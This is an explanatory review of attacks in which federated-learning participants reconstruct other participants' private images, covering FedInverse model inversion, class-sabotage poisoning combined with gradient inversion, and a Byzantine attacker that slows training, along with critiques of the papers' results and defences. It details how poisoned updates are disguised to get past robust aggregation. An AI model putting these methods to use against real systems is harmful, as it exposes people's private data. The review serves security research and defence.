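In the 2017 attack, the generator started from noise and learned to produce images only through the shared model. In *FedInverse* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the attacker first trains its generator on public images of a similar kind, such as photos of strangers. The attacker then joins as an ordinary participant, downloads the shared model in every round, and searches the images its generator can produce for ones the model assigns to a private class. This attack needs no fake class or false labels.

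They tried three published inversion attacks. The simplest comes from *The Secret Revealer* and searches for the random numbers $z$ that give the best picture:

$$\min_z \; -D(G(z)) \; - \; \lambda \log p_w(y \mid G(z))$$

Here $G$ is the trained generator, $D$ is the discriminator trained with it, and $p_w(y \mid G(z))$ is the shared model's probability for the private class $y$. The first term, which is new, penalises pictures that don't look like photos. This rules out most of the meaningless patterns that spoiled earlier model inversion. The second term is the generator's loss from 2017.

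The knowledge-enriched attack also uses the shared model while training the generator. The attacker runs its public photos through the model and trains its discriminator both to spot fakes and to predict the class probabilities the model assigns to those photos. This helps the generator learn more about the features the shared model uses to tell people apart. The attack also searches for a range of random numbers instead of a single list, so it can draw many pictures of the same person. The third attack, called variational, works similarly but uses StyleGAN, a generator design that can mix features from several images.

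In the face test, Wu and colleagues used 30,027 photos of 1,000 people from the CelebA collection as the private data and trained the generator on 30,000 photos of other people. Each round had five participants. The researchers then tested whether a separate classifier could identify the person in each reconstruction. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

| Attack | Right person | Right person among the top five |
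|---|---|---|
| *The Secret Revealer* | 11.3% | 25.4% |
| Knowledge-enriched | 57.8% | 85.5% |
| Variational (on a different shared model) | 36.7% | 63.3% |

These are the best results over ten rounds. Averaging, which Wang and colleagues blamed for the failure of the GAN attack in 2018, doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker isn't trying to influence the model. In a test on digits with 100 participants, ten of them active per round, the knowledge-enriched attack reached 80 per cent by the third round. The attacker can run the search on any version of the model it has saved, so it doesn't have to start early.

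The scores probably overstate how much the pictures look like the victims. Ho and colleagues showed that classifiers often recognise a person in reconstructions that people would reject. The results on digits suggest the same. In the fifth round, the knowledge-enriched attack fooled the classifier 80 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the simplest attack. But its pictures looked much less like real digits, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 176 compared with 17.

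A generator trained on other images can also mislead the attacker. In Wu and colleagues' test, the private digits were 0 to 4, and the generator had trained on 5 to 9. In two rounds the score was exactly 80 per cent with no variation between runs, which suggests that the attack always succeeded on four of the five digits and always failed on the other. Wu and colleagues mention 4s that came out as 9s, an error that a real attacker who had never seen a 4 would have no way to notice.

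The search also includes a term meant to make the pictures more varied. It splits each batch in half and measures how strongly the two halves depend on each other. The paper gives this term a plus sign in the text and a minus sign in the formula, which would have opposite effects. On faces, the term raised the share of correct identifications by at most 2.3 percentage points. Two published defences against model inversion failed to stop the attacks on digits and on CIFAR-10.

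Wu and colleagues say that nobody had studied whether a participant could uncover other participants' data, although their review of earlier work describes the 2017 attack. They add the ready-made generator, which makes the passive version of that attack much stronger. The attack still produces an image representative of the class rather than one of Alice's photos.

### Making one image drown out the others

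To recover an actual photo, a participant has to invert an update. But subtracting its own contribution from the change in the shared model gives it only the sum of everyone else's updates. *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this, in which the attacker poisons the shared model so that it fails on one class and works on all the others. When an honest participant then trains on an image of that class, the image produces a gradient large enough to dominate the sum.

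One of their tests on CIFAR-100 shows why this works. The attacker controlled ten of the 50 participants, and each participant trained on 32 images per round. After the poisoning, the average loss for the sabotaged class was about 30, meaning the model gave the correct answer a probability of less than one in a trillion. The average loss for all other classes was 0.001, a probability of about 0.999.

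In training, the correction to the correct class's score is 1 minus the probability the model gives that class. This correction is almost exactly 1 for an image of the sabotaged class and 0.001 for a typical other image. If one of the 1,280 honest images belongs to the sabotaged class, the other 1,279 corrections add up to about 1.3, and they partly cancel because they apply to different classes. If the model instead gave every image's correct class a probability of 0.5, that image would contribute only 1/1,280 of the total correction.

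The attack has three steps.

1. Build a sabotaged copy of the model. An attacker with images of the target class changes the parameters to raise the loss on them, then trains on its other images to repair the damage to the remaining classes. An attacker without such images first runs model inversion on the shared model and uses the blurry results instead.
2. Upload updates that gradually turn the shared model into the sabotaged copy.
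3. In every later round, compute the change in the shared model and run gradient inversion on it, in case somebody has trained on an image of the target class.

The second step has to get past robust aggregation, the server's filter for abnormal updates. The attacker disguises its update by mixing it with an honest one:

$$\delta_m = \gamma \, \frac{\delta_{\text{poi}}}{\lVert \delta_{\text{poi}} \rVert} + \beta \, \bar{\delta}_{\text{ben}}$$

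Here $\delta_{\text{poi}}$ is the change that would produce the sabotaged model, and $\bar{\delta}_{\text{ben}}$ is the average update that the attacker's participants get by training honestly on their own data. The attacker chooses $\gamma$ and $\beta$ so that the mixture is close to the previous round's combined update, which it finds by comparing two versions of the model. If the server checks for large changes, the attacker can poison more slowly.

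Wei and colleagues used three collections of colour photos and compared their attack with three older attacks, which they ran from a participant's position. *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same work, reports the structural similarity between the reconstructions and the real images in a setup with ten participants.

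| What the attacker knows | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CalTech256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| The target class and some others | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Nothing about the target class | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Best older attack | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Each batch had 32 images, except for CalTech256, which used eight. The older attacks produced only noise. The new reconstructions are far from exact copies, but they show what is in the private photo. The attacker doesn't need a generator, which could have invented the contents.

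Robust aggregation made little difference. Wei and colleagues tested four rules using LPIPS distance, which is lower for better reconstructions. The average distance was 0.38 without a rule and 0.35 or 0.36 with Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which discard updates that are far from the others. The two rules that check updates against trusted data on the server protected victims slightly better, at 0.46 and 0.39. Each average covers only nine reconstructions. In the journal version, Wei and colleagues also write that the similarity stayed above 0.2 in every setting, but the scores printed there go down to 0.12.

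### Where the sabotage works badly

Wei and colleagues usually put only one image of the target class in a round. With two or four, the similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.15, compared with 0.51 for one image in the same setting, and features of one photo appeared in the reconstruction of another. The attack also got worse when one participant held most of a class's images. At 90 per cent, the printed reconstruction had an LPIPS distance of 0.63 and a similarity of 0.15, compared with 0.30 and 0.26 when the images were spread evenly.

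This kind of gradient inversion also works poorly against a participant with many photos of Alice. It works better on a rare image in a large mixed group.

In most tests the attacker also had to control about 20 per cent of the participants, although Wei and colleagues report that the poisoning still succeeded with 7.5 per cent. The attacker has to wait until the model has nearly finished learning, because the other images' gradients are small only then. The 2023 version assumes that each participant uploads one gradient per round, which is easier to invert than the result of several training steps.

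Overall accuracy is only a weak sign of the attack. Without a robust rule, the model's test accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 69.8 per cent to 62.0 or 64.9 when the attacker had limited knowledge, and rose slightly when it knew all the classes. But accuracy on the sabotaged class falls to zero. Wei and colleagues suggest that honest participants check the loss on their own images in every round and leave out any image whose loss suddenly jumps. A participant can do this without trusting anyone, and the sabotage can't work without causing that jump.

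They also argue, without testing it, that differential privacy would fail because the poisoning makes the target's gradient so large. This seems wrong for the usual method, in which each participant limits the length of every image's gradient before adding noise. An honest participant can do this with any model it receives, so the poisoning can't push the gradient above the limit. The target image might still stand out from the others, but the noise would be large enough to hide any single image to the degree set by the chosen privacy budget.

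*Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), a survey of who can carry out gradient inversion, lists one other role for hostile participants, as fake devices that help a malicious server. If the server fills the rest of a round with devices it controls, secure aggregation gives it the sum of the victim's update and updates it already knows.

### A single participant that slows the training down

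Wei and colleagues' attacker waits until the model is mature. The attacker in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to keep the model immature, because gradients usually reveal more early in training. This attacker acts alone and knows the network, the number of participants and the batch size, but has none of the others' data. If the server excludes it, it may rejoin under another name, which is plausible for a phone app but not for a group of five hospitals.

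The attacker works out the combined gradient $g$ from two successive versions of the shared model. It then tries to reconstruct everybody's images at once. To keep the search manageable, it uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short codes and turn the codes back into images. The attacker searches for codes $z$ whose images would have produced the observed gradient:

$$\min_{q,\,z} \; \left\lVert \Phi_q(\hat{g}_1, \dots, \hat{g}_M) - g \right\rVert^2$$

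Here $\hat{g}_1$ is the gradient that the guessed images would give for participant 1, and so on for all $M$ participants. The function $\Phi_q$ is a guess at how the server combines the updates. The attacker tries several, including an average, an approximate median and a random choice of one participant, and keeps whichever fits best.

After each reconstruction, the attacker sends a harmful update. Yue and colleagues tested three kinds:

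- sign flipping, where the attacker reverses its honest gradient and may also enlarge it;
- random numbers instead of a gradient;
- a backdoor, where it trains on images with an added pattern and a wrong label.

If nine honest participants each send an update of 1 for a parameter and the attacker sends −5, the average update is 0.4 instead of 1, so the model learns much more slowly.

Wei and colleagues had already combined poisoning with gradient inversion from a participant's position in 2023. Yue and colleagues don't cite that work. They call the threat new and say that, as far as they know, they are the first to analyse it. They also class the 2017 attacker as honest but curious, although it trained on false labels. Their new contributions are the single attacker, a theoretical limit on its error, and tests of how defences affect the leak.

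### The error bound

The theory concerns the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the typical difference per pixel between a reconstruction and the real image. In round $k$, Yue and colleagues prove that

$$\text{RMSE} \le \min\left\{ O\left(\rho_0 \Delta + \rho_1 \sigma + e_0\right), \; \frac{2v}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}} \right\}$$

$$\Delta = \sqrt{f(w_0) - f(w_{k+1})}, \qquad \rho_0 = 2L_\psi\sqrt{2L_g k}, \qquad \rho_1 = \frac{2\sqrt{2d}\,L_\psi C k}{\sqrt{M}\,B}$$

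The $O$ means that the expression holds up to a constant factor.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $e_0$ | The attacker's largest error on any image at the start of training |
| $\Delta$ | Progress: the square root of how far the loss $f$ has fallen since the start |
| $\sigma$ | The amount of noise that participants add for differential privacy |
| $L_\psi$ | How much a reconstruction can change when the gradient changes a little |
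| $L_g$ | How much the gradient can change when the parameters change a little |
| $C$ | The maximum length of one image's gradient |
| $d$, $M$, $B$ | The numbers of parameters, participants and images per batch |
| $v$, $d_{\text{in}}$ | The length of an image as a list of numbers, and its number of pixels |

The proof starts from the initial error, $e_0$. As the model trains, its gradients move away from the first gradient. The reconstruction changes by at most $L_\psi$ times the distance they move, so the error grows by at most the same amount. The rest of the proof bounds this distance using the decrease in loss and the amount of noise.

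Suppose the loss has fallen by 0.25 after four rounds and by 1 after 16. Then $\Delta$ doubles from 0.5 to 1, and $\rho_0$ also doubles because it grows with the square root of $k$, so the progress term becomes four times as large. The last part of the bound, $2v/\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$, is a cap that applies because two vectors of the same length can't be further apart than twice that length.

A rising upper limit on reconstruction error doesn't prove Yue and colleagues' conclusion that reconstruction gets harder as training goes on. The error could stay the same, or even fall, without exceeding the limit.

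The proof also assumes that every participant sends an honest gradient after a single training step. It does not directly cover an attacker who poisons the training, or participants who take five steps per round, as they did in the experiments. The evidence that the attack works in these conditions therefore comes from the experiments.

### What the attacker recovered

Ten participants trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Each took five local steps per round with batches of 100 images, and most had images from only a few of the ten classes. In the first round, before any poisoning, the attack had an error of 0.29 on digits and 0.33 on clothing, compared with 0.41 and 0.43 for the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues.

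So this improvement came from the autoencoder and the new search, not from the poisoning. Yue and colleagues don't say which images they trained the autoencoder on. If they used MNIST digits, the autoencoder could generate convincing digits without any information from the victims. If its training images included the victims' private ones, it might even have learned to copy them.

These errors don't show whether the attacker recovered a particular image. If pixels run from 0 to 1, which is usual but not stated, a plain grey rectangle of the right brightness has an error of about 0.31 on MNIST and 0.35 on Fashion-MNIST. The new attack's error is only slightly lower, and the 2020 attack's is higher. A sharp 3 in slightly the wrong place reveals a lot about the private image but can have a larger error than the grey rectangle, which reveals nothing.

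The attacker also has too little information. With ten participants and batches of 100, the attacker looks for 1,000 images, or 784,000 pixels, but a network of this kind has only around 50,000 parameters. Its gradient can't determine 784,000 independent pixels, so the autoencoder has to supply most of the detail. Yue and colleagues show a few examples with more recognisable shapes than the older attack produced. They don't check whether these are closer to the private images than to other images of the same class, so it's unclear whether the attack recovered the private images or produced typical images of their class.

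Wilson's thesis from the same university, *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data*, also reconstructs other participants' images from consecutive updates, without poisoning. It then uses diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, to make the results clearer. The same caution applies, because these models can add realistic details that were never in the private photo.

### How much the poisoning helped

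All three kinds of poisoning slowed the training and reduced the attacker's error compared with a passive attacker. Sign flipping tended to reduce the error the most, and it also did the most damage to the shared model.

| What the attacker sends | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest updates | 81.4% | 72.5% |
| Random numbers | 68.5% | 56.6% |
| Backdoor updates | 57.3% | 59.4% |
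| Reversed gradients | 48.1% | 46.7% |

The paper gives exact errors only for the backdoor, after ten rounds. With the network's standard starting values, the backdoor reduced the error from 0.291 to 0.278 on digits and from 0.392 to 0.388 on clothing. The largest improvement, with different starting values, was from 0.277 to 0.247. These gains are small for an attack that lowered the final accuracy on digits by 24 percentage points. Honest participants would surely notice a model that gets half the digits wrong, and they might stop training.

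Poisoning could help an attacker reach images used in later rounds, since each participant trains on only part of its data in a round. An attacker who only wants images from the first round has no reason to poison training.

### When robust aggregation helps the attacker

Yue and colleagues also tested four robust aggregation rules. Median takes the middle value for each parameter. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. DnC discards the updates that stand out most along the direction in which all the updates vary most. FreqFed groups the updates and keeps the largest group.

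With a passive attacker, all four rules made the reconstructions better, even though there was no poisoning to remove. The honest participants had very different images, so some of their updates looked abnormal and the server discarded them. This left fewer people's images mixed together in the combined update and made the model learn more slowly.

Krum is the extreme case because the server uses one participant's update and ignores the other nine. The change in the shared model is that participant's full update, which otherwise only the server would see. The attacker gets this update but doesn't know whose it is.

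The accuracy on digits shows the cost of the rules when nobody poisons the training, and their benefit when somebody does.

| Rule | Passive attacker | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 49.5% |
| DnC | 69.8% | 58.0% |
| FreqFed | 74.7% | 67.2% |
| Median | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| Krum | 59.2% | 53.2% |

A rule can protect privacy if it stops the poisoning without losing too many honest updates. Median did this against sign flipping on clothing images, raising the accuracy from 45.6 to 60.4 per cent and increasing the attacker's error. DnC raised the accuracy just as much in the same test, but could still leave the attacker with better reconstructions than no defence would. So a server can't tell from the accuracy whether its rule has reduced the leak. Yue and colleagues estimate that a badly chosen defence improves the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15 per cent.

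Wei and colleagues' results don't show the same clear pattern, probably because their attack doesn't depend on a slow or immature model. It works as long as the rules accept its disguised updates, which they mostly do.

### When local noise helps the attacker

In another test, the honest participants added noise to their own gradients, with record-level privacy budgets of 3.3, 1.7 and 1.2. During the first 20 rounds, more noise led to a lower reconstruction error, even compared with no noise. Later, the strongest noise made the reconstructions worse. Yue and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of noise. It hides the images, but it also keeps the model immature, which makes reconstruction easier.

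The amount of noise makes this explanation doubtful. At the strongest setting, for a network of about 50,000 parameters, the noise in a round's combined update has more than twice the norm of the largest honest signal the rules allow. With so little signal, the search may have returned typical images from the autoencoder. Such images can have a low pixel error without containing anything private, like the grey rectangle. Running the attack on pure noise would have settled this. Guo and colleagues ran that test in 2025 on another attack that relies on a generator.

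Combining noise with robust aggregation gave mixed results. Against sign flipping on clothing images, adding noise to DnC or Median increased the attacker's error. Krum with noise did worse than no defence against both the backdoor and sign flipping. With the backdoor, it also cut accuracy on clothing images from 58.9 to 17.6 per cent.
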